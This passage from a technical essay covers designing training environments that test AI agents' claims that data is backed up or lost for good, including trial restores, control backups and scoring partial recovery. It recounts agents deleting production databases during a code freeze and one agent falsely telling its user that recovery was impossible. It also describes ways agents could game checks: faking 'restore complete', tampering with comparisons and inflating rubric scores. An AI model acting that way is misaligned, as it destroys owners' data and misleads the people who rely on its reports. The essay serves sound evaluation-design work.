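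Those choices are reasonable for helping an agent finish a task, and the gap in Git history affected few of the 82 tasks, but they could produce wrong verdicts about backups. Suppose the shop's agent says at step 20 that Git holds a copy of every invoice, but doesn't save that copy until step 25, just before it deletes the files. If a tester then rewinds the workspace to step 20, this restores the ordinary files but leaves the Git history unchanged. The tester finds the later copy and passes a claim that was false when the agent made it.

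The test can just as easily fail a sound backup. If the agent stored a sound dump in a folder that the system treats as a cache, the rewind would delete it. If the tester built a fresh copy from the saved files alone, the database password would be missing and the restore would fail. Saving the whole disk avoids these problems. Where that is impractical, the environment needs a list of excluded paths and shouldn't score claims that depend on those paths.

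A snapshot of the sandbox can't restore a database that runs on another company's server. Guo and colleagues handle some of these cases with compensating actions, which are operations that undo earlier ones. Their system sits between the agent and the database, saves the old rows before each change, and notes which new rows the change creates. To roll back, it reverses the changes, starting with the latest. It refuses requests that it can't undo.

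This approach rolls back the only copy of the database, so it doesn't provide a second one for testing. Guo and colleagues stop copied sandboxes from using such a service. Some databases can create separate branches of their data, which would solve the problem, but for training, running the database inside the sandbox is usually simpler. An environment that uses compensating actions must keep the saved rows where the trial restore can't use them, as it would a snapshot.

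Sent messages are even harder to handle. A training environment will normally use a simulated mail server so that no real customer receives anything. If that server is inside the sandbox, rolling back the sandbox also erases the sent emails, which makes an irreversible action look reversible. The environment should keep its record of outgoing messages outside the sandbox, where a rollback can't change it.

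## Running a trial restore

Outside AI, testing a backup by restoring it is routine advice. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for customers of a cloud-hosting company, begins with the warning that "a backup you have never restored is unverified." Railway recommends that customers regularly create an empty scratch database, load a dump into it, compare the row counts with the live database, look at a few recent rows in the most important tables, and delete the scratch database. It also recommends recording how long the restore took and how old the dump was.

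Some companies automate trial restores. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers scheduled restore tests that time each restore and delete the restored copy afterwards. Customers can add their own check before the deletion, such as a request to a server's health-check address. Veeam, which sells backup software, has a similar test that runs in an isolated virtual environment. Its full test of a Windows or Linux computer needs a backup of the whole machine or its system volumes, so a shop that had only backed up its invoice folder couldn't use it.

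*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found that researchers study rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work.

A trial restore can be stricter in a training environment, because the environment holds a complete reference state to compare the restored data with. Railway's customer can only compare the dump with a live database that has changed since the dump was made. But the training environment also needs more safeguards, because training will reinforce any trick that gets a false claim accepted.

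### The procedure

1. Freeze the claim. Store the agent's report and its answers in the fixed fields where the agent can't change them, and settle the standard for passing.
2. Copy the sandbox. Start a new one from the snapshot of the moment when the agent made the claim, with no connection to the original sandbox or the reference state.
3. Cause the loss that the claim is meant to cover, including the loss of any copies that would disappear with the original. Confirm that the data is gone.
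4. Run the recovery procedure that the agent stated, using only the accounts, passwords and tools that the claim allows. Stop when the stated time runs out.
5. Shut off the restorer's access to the copy, then compare the result with the reference state item by item.
6. Run functional tests to find out whether people and programs can use what came back.
7. Record the result and discard the copy.

In the shop, "everything is backed up" implies that the owner could lose the live data and get it back. So the environment deletes the whole orders database and invoice folder in the copy. It leaves the dump alone because the agent saved it in a different folder. Then it logs in as the owner, creates an empty database and loads the dump.

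The restore brings back all 10,000 order rows, with every value identical to the reference state, but none of the 500 invoices. In the functional test, the owner can open an old order but gets an error when clicking through to its invoice. This is a partial recovery, meaning that the restore brings back only some of the claimed data. The agent's claim is true of the orders but not the invoices, and the scoring rule determines how much credit the agent should get.

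The claim "the deletion can be undone" needs a slightly different test. The snapshot is taken after the deletion, so the environment only has to confirm the loss before running the procedure. The procedure brings back the old orders but not their invoices. The invoices for newer orders are in the folder throughout, because the agent never deleted them, and counting them as recovered would overstate what the procedure recovered. The environment should therefore list what is missing before the restore begins and count only those items.

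### What the simulated loss must destroy

An agent that says data is "backed up" hasn't said which kinds of loss the backup would survive. A dump in another folder on the same disk survives a mistaken deletion, but not a disk failure. Someone who takes control of the agent's account may also destroy any copy that the account can delete. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested this last kind of loss on the files that hold an agent's memory, instructions and settings. Backups that the agent's account couldn't write to survived attempts to destroy them from that account, and they reversed every corruption that the researchers tried.

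The task should therefore specify the loss being simulated, and the environment should remove everything that would be lost. If the environment keeps a copy that would have been lost, the result is a false pass, meaning the check accepts an untrue claim.

An incident from April 2026 shows how easily a tester could make this mistake. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, kept its production database with Railway. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, its founder, Jeremy Crane, said a coding agent had deleted the database and all its volume-level backups (copies of the virtual disk that holds the data) in a single call to Railway's programming interface. The outage lasted 30 hours.

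In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion of the volume cascaded to the customer's backups, which then appeared unavailable in the customer's interface. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site. It recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), but Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy it used.

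Suppose an agent had told PocketOS beforehand that its database was safe because it had volume backups. A trial restore that deleted only the tables would have left those backups intact, and the claim would have passed. A trial restore that deleted the volume, with the same cascade to its backups, would have failed when run with the customer's access. It might have succeeded with the access of Railway's staff, so the customer's failed restore wouldn't have proved that the data was gone for good. The tester therefore has to choose both the right data to delete and the right level of access for the restore.

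An environment that imitates a hosting service also needs to reproduce the deletion rules in force at the time the claim is about, because those rules can change. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that deletions through the API used to take effect immediately, but customers now have 48 hours to undo them, and Railway delays deleting the backups too.

Finally, the environment has to confirm that the loss took effect. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests how coding agents cope with the leftovers of earlier work, runs each task's original checking program on the reconstructed sandbox before an agent starts, to make sure that it still fails. The environment can make a similar check for a backup by running the comparison from step 5 once before the restore. If the comparison finds any of the supposedly lost orders, perhaps because the database server still has them in memory, the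 environment must fix the simulated loss before going on.

### Where the restored data came from

A perfect match with the reference state doesn't show which copy the data came from, because an invoice restored from the environment's snapshot is byte-for-byte identical to one restored from a real backup.

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that resume interrupted work. In its example, an agent has an approved draft of a document and a newer one that failed a required check. The agent could restore the failed draft exactly and later repair it into a valid document, but it would still have started from a version that the rules excluded. Zhang and Liu reproduced this in controlled file tests and concluded that the source of a restore and the permission to use it need a separate check.

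The best protection for a trial restore is to keep the snapshot and the reference state inaccessible from the copy, and to run the comparison from outside the copy after the restorer has stopped. This also guards against the recovery procedure itself. The agent wrote that code, and it could print "restore complete" without restoring anything, or tamper with a comparison program it could access.

Logging the files and network addresses the procedure uses would help catch sources the designers didn't anticipate. For instance, if the missing invoices came from an old copy on the shop's mail server, the owner could recover them, but that recovery shouldn't be credited to the agent's dump.

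### Who performs the restore

A trial restore can fail on a good backup if the restorer is incompetent, and it can succeed on an incomplete one if the restorer supplies what is missing. Which of these errors is likely depends on who carries out the restore.

A fixed script can run the agent's commands exactly as the agent wrote them. This uses few resources, is consistent, and tests the instructions the owner received. But a misspelled folder name would make the restore fail even if the backup were good. If the environment's designers write the script instead, they may correct the folder name or add a missing password without noticing that the owner couldn't have restored the backup from the agent's instructions.

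The agent that made the backup can correct such slips because it remembers what it did, which is a problem if it also runs the trial restore. It may know a password that it never passed on, and if it displayed some of the order rows while working, it could retype them from its conversation history. The owner has neither the password nor the history. If the agent's reward depends on the result, training may favour this kind of help.

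A different agent, with only the report and the owner's access, is closer to the position of the person who would one day need the backup. But it may be bad at restoring things. In *SecondChance*, the researchers carried out working fixes for 57 of the errors in their dataset before testing any model, so they knew those errors were fixable. Twelve of them were never corrected by any model. Six of the 57 involved a deleted record in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps. Ten open-weight models each tried to repair all six, with guidance on how to do it, and restored the record in only 2 of 60 runs. Using those runs to test whether the records were recoverable would have given the wrong answer 58 times.

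These agents were repairing mistakes mid-task, not loading backups, and the strongest model in the study wasn't tested on AppWorld. A capable agent with a standard database dump should do much better. Still, an agent's failed restore is weak evidence that the backup is unusable.

It makes sense to start with a script that runs the stated commands exactly as written. If the script fails, a different agent can try the same backup in a fresh copy. If that agent succeeds, the backup is sound but the instructions are faulty, so the environment can mark the claim's "procedure" field as wrong without marking the data as lost. If both attempts fail, the tester needs to use the controls described below to check whether the script and the agent could have restored any backup.

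### Comparing the result with the original

Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments show that checking whether restored data equals the original can mislead in two ways. A restore can match the parts that the tester compared while losing something else, or it can match the original perfectly by destroying work that somebody did later.

Their file experiment covered the second problem. A tool edited four versions of a text file, which had different character sets and line endings. They then tried three ways of undoing each edit in four situations, which gave 48 observations. The table shows 36 of them. All four versions behaved alike in every cell.

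| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole old file | Put it back only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the old text with later edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit erased | Restore stops, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit erased | Restore stops, later edit kept | Restore stops, later edit kept |

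In the other 12 observations no saved copy of the file was available, so the system treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it.

Waghmare and Sufi then tested six Git and SQLite tools in 16 scenarios, each run with two sets of text. Repeating all 32 observations gave the same results. For Git, they compared the position of the branch, the staged changes, the working files and the markers of a pending merge.

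The registry's "restorable" label was wrong for a pending merge. While someone is combining two lines of work, Git keeps a few small files marking the merge as in progress. The agent's tool committed the merge, and Waghmare and Sufi then applied the documented undo, a "soft reset". This restored the branch, the staged changes and the working files, but not the three merge markers. Without them, the next commit would have no link to the other line of work. The same undo worked completely after an ordinary commit. A tester who tried only ordinary commits, or compared only the working files, would have wrongly confirmed the label.

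SQLite's AUTOINCREMENT feature, which numbers new rows, relies on an internal table called sqlite_sequence. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table with this feature and then deleted the table, SQLite left sqlite_sequence behind, empty. This is harmless for most purposes. The restore passes if only the user's tables must match, but fails if the whole list of tables must match.

In a third, more worrying result, the agent's tool created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The new row was lost, but because the database matched its original state exactly, a comparison with the reference state would have given the restore full marks. In a stranger failure with Git, a colleague made a commit after the agent's, and the undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk.

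Another scenario tested a promise that an agent might easily make, that ROLLBACK can undo a tool's update to a row. The command did nothing, because the tool had already committed the change. Restoring a saved copy of the old values worked, even when someone had since edited a different row. When someone had edited the same row, the restore left that row alone, as it was designed to do.

A trial restore of the shop's deletion should therefore include some later work. Before running the procedure, the environment could add order number 10,001 and mark one of the surviving orders as shipped. The correct result is then the old orders plus these two changes. A procedure that copies back only the missing rows will pass. One that replaces the whole database with the dump will bring back every old order and still fail. (Waghmare and Sufi made their later changes one at a time, so their results don't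 show what happens when customers are placing orders during the restore.)

Even if the restored data matches the original, the shop may not be able to use it. Railway's drill, for example, loads the dump with an option that ignores who owned each table in the original database. That is fine if one account owns everything. But if the shop's website logs in with its own account, that account may no longer have permission to read the restored tables. All 10,000 rows would then match, but customers would see an error page. A functional test that opens an old order through the website would catch this.

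Conversely, the website might take new orders well even with half of the old ones missing, so functional tests can't replace the comparison.

### Controls and repeated runs

Before trusting the test's verdicts, its designers should run it on backups whose quality they already know. For the shop, they could use these:

| Planted backup | Correct result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
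| Complete copy of orders and invoices | 10,000 rows and 500 files | The restorer, the sandbox copy or the comparison |
| None at all | Nothing returns | The loss was incomplete, or the restorer can reach the snapshot |
| Empty file with the dump's name | Nothing returns | The test looks for a file instead of data |
| Dump that lacks 100 orders | 9,900 matching rows | The comparison misses absent rows |
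| Dump with one altered price | 9,999 matching rows | The comparison counts rows without reading them |

The known-good backup should resemble the one being tested, because a restorer that can load a database dump may still fail to unpack an encrypted archive.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recovery from network faults, shows how to use such a control in scoring. Agents attempted each business task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, the fault was that the server carried out a request but its reply never arrived. The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. Among pairs in which the normal run succeeded, they completed 46.72% of the runs with a fault. The figure over all pairs was lower (39.03%) because it included tasks that the agents couldn't do even without a fault. On one task they failed all 240 normal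 runs, so the researchers gave no recovery rate for it.

A trial restore can follow the same rule. If the restorer fails on the known-good backup, the environment should record no verdict on the agent's backup and neither reward nor penalize the agent for that claim.

Sah and colleagues also checked their scoring programs against 72 adversarial cases, and the programs handled all of them correctly. They found that with simple retries, 53.33% of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge to a customer. A restorer that loses its connection and loads the dump again could likewise duplicate orders, so each new attempt should start from a fresh copy.

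Resetting a used copy is riskier than discarding it. *Sandman* (2026), which presents a sandbox service for reinforcement learning, reports a test that graded code patches in reused sandboxes, some of which contained planted leftovers from earlier runs. With a plain reset, 64 of 787 gradings had wrong outcomes. With added checks of each sandbox's state before reuse, none did, but those checks didn't cover everything in a sandbox.

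Some restores will succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, for example because a script might start loading the dump before the database server is ready. Repeated runs can reveal this if the random events differ between them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots without fixing the random seed. Five copies of the same state disagreed in 17 of 24 states at a tool-failure rate of 5% and in 22 of 24 at a rate of 20%, and a shared seed would have hidden these disagreements.

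The designers need to decide in advance how to combine the results of repeated trial restores. Suppose a sound backup restores successfully 90% of the time, an unreliable one restores a third of the time, and the attempts are independent. If one success in three attempts is enough, the sound backup passes 99.9% of the time and the unreliable one passes 70% of the time. If two successes are required, the sound backup passes 97% of the time and the unreliable one 26%. The second rule distinguishes the two much better, and it lowers the sound backup's pass rate by less than three percentage points.

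Conflicting results from repeated restores don't show whether the environment or the agent's backup is at fault. *Sandman* has a rule that retires a sandbox when its verdict contradicts an earlier one on the same patch and tests. In trials, the rule removed two of three faulty sandboxes early, but it also removed three healthy ones because the outcomes were unstable. Running a known-good backup alongside each repeat helps to tell these causes apart. If the known-good backup fails about as often as the agent's, the environment is probably at fault, and its designers should repair it before they score the claim. If it succeeds every time, the instability probably comes from the agent's backup or its instructions, and the owner would face it too.

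## Testing claims that data is lost for good

Suppose the shop's agent makes the opposite mistake. It deletes the old invoices, notices that the dump doesn't include them, and reports that they are gone for good. But in this version of the shop, the server moves deleted files to a trash folder, and every invoice is still there. The usual trial restore runs the procedure that the agent named, but here the agent hasn't named one because it says none exists.

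### Why one failed restore isn't enough

A claim that data is lost for good means that no procedure can recover it. One successful restore therefore disproves the claim, provided it came from a copy that the owner could really have used. A failed restore doesn't confirm the claim, because a different procedure might still work.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiment with web browsers shows how easily a tester could mistake recoverable data for lost data. They entered text in a form, closed the tab without submitting it, and then tried to recover the text. In Chromium and Firefox, opening the page's address again produced an empty form, but reopening the closed tab exactly restored text in an ordinary text box. A tester who tried only the address would have declared the draft lost. Neither method recovered the text in Safari, and neither recovered text from a rich-text editor in any of the three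 browsers. Even for those cases, Waghmare and Sufi say only that these two methods didn't recover the text, which doesn't prove permanent loss.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025 an agent falsely claimed that a real company's data was lost for good. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

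The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore the data, according to his July 19 post, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. These accounts rest mainly on Lemkin's own posts, but he had little reason to invent the recovery.

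The agent could have checked its answer, since The Stack (2025) quotes Replit's documentation as saying that a rollback included "any database changes". Nobody has established whether the agent made up its answer or just didn't know about the feature. A trial restore would have shown that the claim was false, but not why the agent made it.

A false claim that data is lost can do as much damage as a false claim about a backup. The owner may overwrite the surviving copy while rebuilding the system, or let that copy expire. A Railway customer who believed such a claim for three days would miss the 48-hour window for undoing a deletion.

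### Who is searching, and with what access

Lemkin could run the rollback himself, but Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, needed help to restore his database. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), he describes how a coding agent destroyed the platform's live infrastructure, including the database, on the night of February 26. He looked for the automatic backups in his AWS console and found none. The event log showed that AWS had made a backup at 2 a.m., but he couldn't open that backup.

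AWS's support staff confirmed that the database and all its backups had been deleted, but they found a copy on their side that Grigorev couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev couldn't have recovered the data himself that night, but a claim that nobody could recover it would have been false.

Providers can also be wrong about whether data can be recovered. Railway recovered PocketOS's data after indicating, according to Tom's Hardware, that it couldn't recover the database or any backups.

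So an agent that claims data is lost needs to state whose access and how much effort it is assuming. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the official American guidance on wiping disks, defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", rather than permanently impossible for everyone. For the shop, a testable claim would be that the owner can't recover the invoices with an ordinary login and a day's work.

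### Building tasks with a known answer

The designers of a training environment have an advantage over Grigorev and AWS because they put the data there. They can fill the invoices with random names and amounts, so that no copy exists outside the sandbox and nobody can guess the contents. They can then decide which copies survive inside the sandbox.

| Where a copy may survive | How the owner could use it | How to remove it |
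|---|---|---|
| Trash folder | Move the files back | Empty the folder |
| Git history | Check out an older version | Remove the old commits and make Git purge them, because deleting a branch leaves them recoverable for a while |
| Database logs | Start from an older full copy of the server's files and replay the logged changes up to the deletion | Delete the logs or the older copy |
| A running program that still has the deleted file open | Copy the contents out through the operating system | Stop the program |

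If the list is complete, removing everything on it guarantees that the data is lost, so the environment can mark "gone for good" as true without searching. Whether the claim is true also depends on how exact the recovered data must be. Someone might regenerate a usable invoice from the order's row in the database, which would refute the claim if the task asked only for something to send to the customer, but not if it asked for identical files.

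Leaving one copy of the data in place creates a paired task in which the correct answer is that the data can be recovered. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) uses such pairs in simulated robotics. In one task, a robot arm moves an object close to the edge of a table, and the arm can't reach the object if it falls. The paired task is identical except for a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. For robots trained without resets, the share of test runs that ended in an unrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95% as the target moved closer to the edge. With the shelf, the share stayed at zero, although the object left the table just as often. This shows that the failures came from irreversibility, not from a harder task.

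In the shop example, the two versions should look the same until the agent opens the trash folder, which contains the invoices in one version and is empty in the other. An agent that always gives the same answer, whether "gone for good" or "recoverable", is right half the time, so it has to check the folder to do better. The designers can confirm the labels by running the same restore in both versions, which should succeed with the copy in place and fail without it.

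That check covers only the copy they varied, and they may have forgotten another one. Related work also suggests some caution about "impossible" labels. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) hid tools that tasks seemed to need in order to make those tasks infeasible. GPT-5.5 nevertheless received credit for completing 223 of them, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 460. Either the models found another route or the benchmarks' scoring programs accepted incomplete work, and either would be a problem for a backup task.

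A single genuine recovery disproves a "lost" label, so before training, the designers can have a capable agent try to recover the supposedly lost data and reward it for getting anything back. They should also review any training rollout that recovers "lost" data, after first ruling out a leak from the environment's own snapshot, which would be a fault in the sandbox rather than the label.

### Searching with a fixed budget

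Sometimes the designers can't list every copy, for instance when they built the sandbox from an image of a real company's server. They can give an independent restorer the owner's access and a fixed budget of time or computing, and ask it to recover the data by any legitimate means. If it succeeds, the claim of loss is false. If it fails, the verdict should be "not found within this budget", with a record of the access it had, the tools it used and the places it searched.

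Shaik and Venkataraman label their robot data in a similar way. Their program saves the simulator's state, tries recovery routines suited to the task, and then restores the saved state. It labels a state irreversible only if every attempt fails. It gave that label to 28.3% of the 44.9 million recorded steps.

They describe this as a strict lower bound on irreversibility, but it seems to be an upper bound. The states that the program recovered are certainly recoverable, and a better search might have recovered some of the others. That would make 28.3% the most that could be irreversible. In some of their tasks, recovery is physically impossible, as when a force pulls the robot in harder than its motors can push. Anyone who treats a failed search for the shop's invoices as proof of loss will make the same kind of error, and will mark some false claims of loss as true.

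A failed search is stronger evidence of real loss when the restorer is better at finding copies. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks have a surviving copy, and the restorer finds 80% of those copies. It recovers the data in 40 tasks and fails in 60, of which 50 are real losses and ten are copies it missed. A failed search therefore means real loss 83% of the time. If the restorer finds 95% of the copies, that rises to 95%. At the success rate of the *SecondChance* agents, 2 in 60, a failed search would mean real loss only 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected without a search.

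How strongly a failed restore supports a claim that data is lost also depends on how common real loss is. If 90 of 100 tasks have a surviving copy, a restorer that finds 80% of those copies will fail on 28 tasks, but the data is lost in only 10 of them.

The designers can measure the restorer's success rate by running it on tasks where they have planted a copy. They should do this separately for each hiding place, since a restorer that always checks the trash folder may never check the database logs. A larger budget will usually raise the rate, but failing to find a copy doesn't prove that none exists, however large the budget.

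### PERMANENCE and modelled answers

A simulator can avoid the search altogether by calculating the answer from its own rules. *PERMANENCE*, a small training environment, does this for predictions that an agent makes before it acts. The agent states a level from R2 to R5 and its confidence, then chooses an action. The environment works out the correct level from the state of a simulated filesystem, Git repository or database. (These levels aren't Waghmare and Sufi's classes. Here R4 covers damage that a surviving copy can still repair, and R5 means permanent loss.)

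The filesystem simulator tracks four recovery layers: the live files, the trash, timestamped backups and the set of files that Git tracks. Deleting a folder is R4 if it has a backup, and R5 if it has no backup, Git doesn't track it and the trash is switched off. The other simulators follow similar rules. Overwriting commits on a shared Git server is R4 if another clone still has them and R5 if none does. Dropping a database table is R4 if a saved copy exists and R5 otherwise. The same command can therefore have different correct answers, so the agent can't succeed by memorising which commands are dangerous.

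The developers trained a Llama 3.2 model with GRPO for 1,200 episodes, or attempts, on a single graphics card. They report that it got 24 of 24 valid held-out scenarios right, with no "catastrophic miscalls". The result is encouraging for such a small run, but 24 scenarios are thin evidence. Even if they were independent, a model with a true error rate of about 12% would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting them all right. The project's page doesn't define "valid", which could exclude scenarios where the model's answer was unusable. It also doesn't state the reward formula, though the running service offers a way to inspect the scoring rubric. The developers don't appear to have published a write-up or the code.

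The simulator also differs from a restore because it looks up a backup and returns R4 without anyone loading that backup. A truncated file or a missing password would change its answer only if the developers had modeled that fault, whereas an actual restore would fail even if nobody had anticipated it.

For claims of loss, the comparison is reversed. Once all the recovery layers are empty, R5 is correct by definition, and no number of failed restores could give the same certainty. But this certainty holds only in the simulation. On a real server, a program might still have the deleted file open, and the data would then be recoverable through a layer the simulator doesn't have.

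The two methods work well together. An environment can check claims of loss against its list of surviving copies, and run a restore whenever the list includes one.

### "I found no way" and "there is no way"

If an agent writes "the invoices cannot be recovered", the environment should check that claim against the surviving copies. "I found no way to recover the invoices" describes only the agent's own search, so the environment should check it against the log of what the agent did.

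The table assumes the log shows that the agent carried out the search it describes. If the agent claims to have checked the trash folder but did not open it, its report is false in every row.

| What the environment knows | "It cannot be recovered" | "I found no way to recover it" |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can reach a surviving copy | False | Accurate, but the search missed a copy |
| No copy survives | True | Accurate |
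| A search failed, but there may be other copies | Unresolved | Accurate |

An accurate report of a careless search is weak evidence that data is gone, so the environment also has to judge where the agent looked. *GroundEval* (2026), which tests agents on questions about company records, has a set of tasks for this. In one, the agent has to say whether anybody wrote a review after a particular incident. The agent must both answer "no" correctly and have checked the places where the review would have been. The benchmark generates a list of these places along with each question. For the shop, the list might contain the trash folder, the Git history and the database server's backup folder.

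With a checklist, an agent may learn to open every expected folder without reading what is inside. Paired tasks reduce the need for a checklist, because an agent that doesn't read the contents can't tell the two versions apart. The checklist is more useful where the designers can't build pairs.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying how business agents should behave, distinguishes a lookup that worked and found nothing from one that failed, and counts an empty result as a real "no" only if the source covers what the agent was asked about. Grigorev met both problems in one evening, and neither result justified saying that the data was gone. His list of backups was empty but didn't cover a copy visible only to AWS, and the backup in the event log wouldn't open.

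*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) uses prompts that give language models a similar rule for answering questions from supplied evidence. A model may give a definite negative only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question, and must otherwise answer "unknown". Records that are complete for a different period or collection don't count. For example, a full listing of the shop's trash folder from last week wouldn't show whether yesterday's invoices are in the folder now.

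A careful agent in the shop might therefore write that it checked the trash folder, the Git history and the server's backup folder and found no copy of the invoices, but that it can't see the hosting company's own backups. The environment can check each of these statements against the log and the agent's permissions, and the owner learns to contact the hosting company next. The environment should mark a vague "I found no way" as incomplete, because an agent that gets full marks for a cautious answer without details has little reason to search.

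## Scoring partial recovery

The trial restore of the shop's dump brought back all 10,000 orders and none of the 500 invoices. An environment needs two scores for that result, one for how much came back and one for how accurately the agent described it. An agent that reported that the dump covered the orders but not the invoices would score poorly only on the backup, while one that made the same dump and reported that everything was safe would score poorly on both.

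Merging the scores hides this difference. Suppose the environment averages them, and orders and invoices each count for half of each score. The honest agent gets 50% for recovery and 100% for accuracy, an average of 75%. Another agent saves everything but wrongly reports that the invoices are lost. It gets 100% for recovery and 50% for accuracy, which also averages 75%. The average doesn't show that the first agent needs to make better backups and the second needs to report on them more accurately.

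*SecondChance* scores agents' attempts to repair mistakes by recording separately whether the agent corrected the error, left other data intact, finished the task and told the user. With repair guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 18 fixable errors in customer-service tasks but never met the full standard, which requires all four, plus following the company's policy and making no false claims. GPT-6.1-sol met it 13 times. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own tests left the original error in place.

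The recovery score also has to come from the restore alone. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its answers met a set of written criteria as it was trained against them, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. To measure how much these claims had inflated the scores, the researchers regraded the answers with a judge that gave the claims no credit and had to quote supporting text.

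### Three answers for one restore

The shop recovered all 10,000 orders but none of the 500 invoices. Its score is 95.2% by item count, or 50% if orders and invoices carry equal weight. If the owner needs to reprint an old invoice, the score for that purpose is 0%.

All three come from one formula. For each class of data, divide the number of items recovered, *r*, by the number that should have come back, *n*. Then take the weighted average:

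*R* = (*w*₁ × *r*₁/*n*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂/*n*₂ + …) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Suppose a restore recovers all 10,000 orders but none of the 500 invoices. Weighting orders and invoices by their number gives a score of about 95%, and weighting them equally gives 50%. If all the weight goes on being able to reprint invoices, the score is zero. Other weightings are just as easy to defend. Weighting by volume, for example, gives about 2% if each order takes up 200 bytes and each invoice 200 kilobytes.

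The restore recovered all of the orders and none of the invoices, so *R* equals the orders' share of the total weight. Anyone who sets the weights after seeing this result can therefore choose the score.

The shop's gap exists in real products. According to Supabase's *Database Backups*, as of May 2024, the hosting company's database backups included only metadata about the files customers kept in its separate storage service, not the files themselves. A restore would bring back the list of invoices but not the invoice files, and a row count wouldn't reveal that they were missing.

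### Who sets the weights, and when

The right weights depend on what the owner needs the data for. The US *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from NIST, calls for setting such priorities before any disaster. Planners work with managers and the people responsible for each business process to establish what an outage would do and how long the process could stop, then rank the system's parts for recovery. In one of the guide's examples, invoice processing can be down for 72 hours but report preparation for only 30. A shop with customers waiting for invoices might well need invoice processing back first.

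In a training environment, the designers stand in for the owner, so they should write the weights into the scoring program before the rollout begins. If a language model chose the weights afterwards, the agent's description of the invoices as "only supporting documents" could lead it to give them little weight. The weights also need to be the same for every attempt at a task, because GRPO compares the scores within a group.

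Fixed weights don't seem to hurt performance much. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, compared one set of weights for all tasks with weights that a judge model generated for each task. The fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on three models, with almost no change in usefulness. The experiment didn't involve backups, and its judge produced the weights along with the criteria, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge sets the weights after seeing the result.

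### Padding and hard thresholds

Item counts are easy to inflate. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 small log files and backs them up along with the orders. If the environment counts everything on the disk, recovery rises to 110,000 of 110,500 items, or 99.5%, even though the invoices are still missing. Counting only items in the reference state prevents this trick.

Partial credit doesn't stop the agent from saving whatever is easiest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained small models on medical questions, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. Under that sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as the right decision about emergency care. The score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

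The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training anything, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Designers of a backup task can run the same kind of check by starting with a perfect restore and removing things from it. Under the item count, removing every invoice lowers the score by 4.8 points, as does removing 500 orders that nobody will ever look at. Designers who think these losses should not count equally need different weights.

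A recovery fraction also ignores anything the restore adds. If the restorer loads the dump twice, the result contains all 10,000 orders plus 10,000 duplicates, but still scores 100%. One remedy is to replace *r*/*n* with *r*/(*n* + *x*), where *x* is the number of items that shouldn't be there. The double load then scores 50%. Scoring lists for written answers have a similar bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something. After training, models met 42.5% of those criteria, up from 27.6%, while their success at avoiding unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The study doesn't establish that the weighting caused these changes.

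Using a pass mark instead of a fraction creates its own loopholes. If 95% counts as full recovery, the shop's restore passes even though it recovers no invoices. An agent above the mark gains nothing by saving more, and an agent at 60% gains nothing by reaching 90%. A threshold causes the same problem in the accuracy score. If a claim counts as accurate when it is within five percentage points of the measured result, the false claim "Everything is recoverable" passes, because it means 100% and the item count is 95.2%.

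Partial credit also has a practical benefit in training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that a pass/fail check can produce only two reward levels, whereas several separately scored criteria can rank bad, partial and nearly complete answers. This matters most when complete success is rare, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt scores zero. In *Lost in Recovery*, even the most capable models failed to recover completely on desktop tasks when told to do so.

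### Must-have items and the links between records

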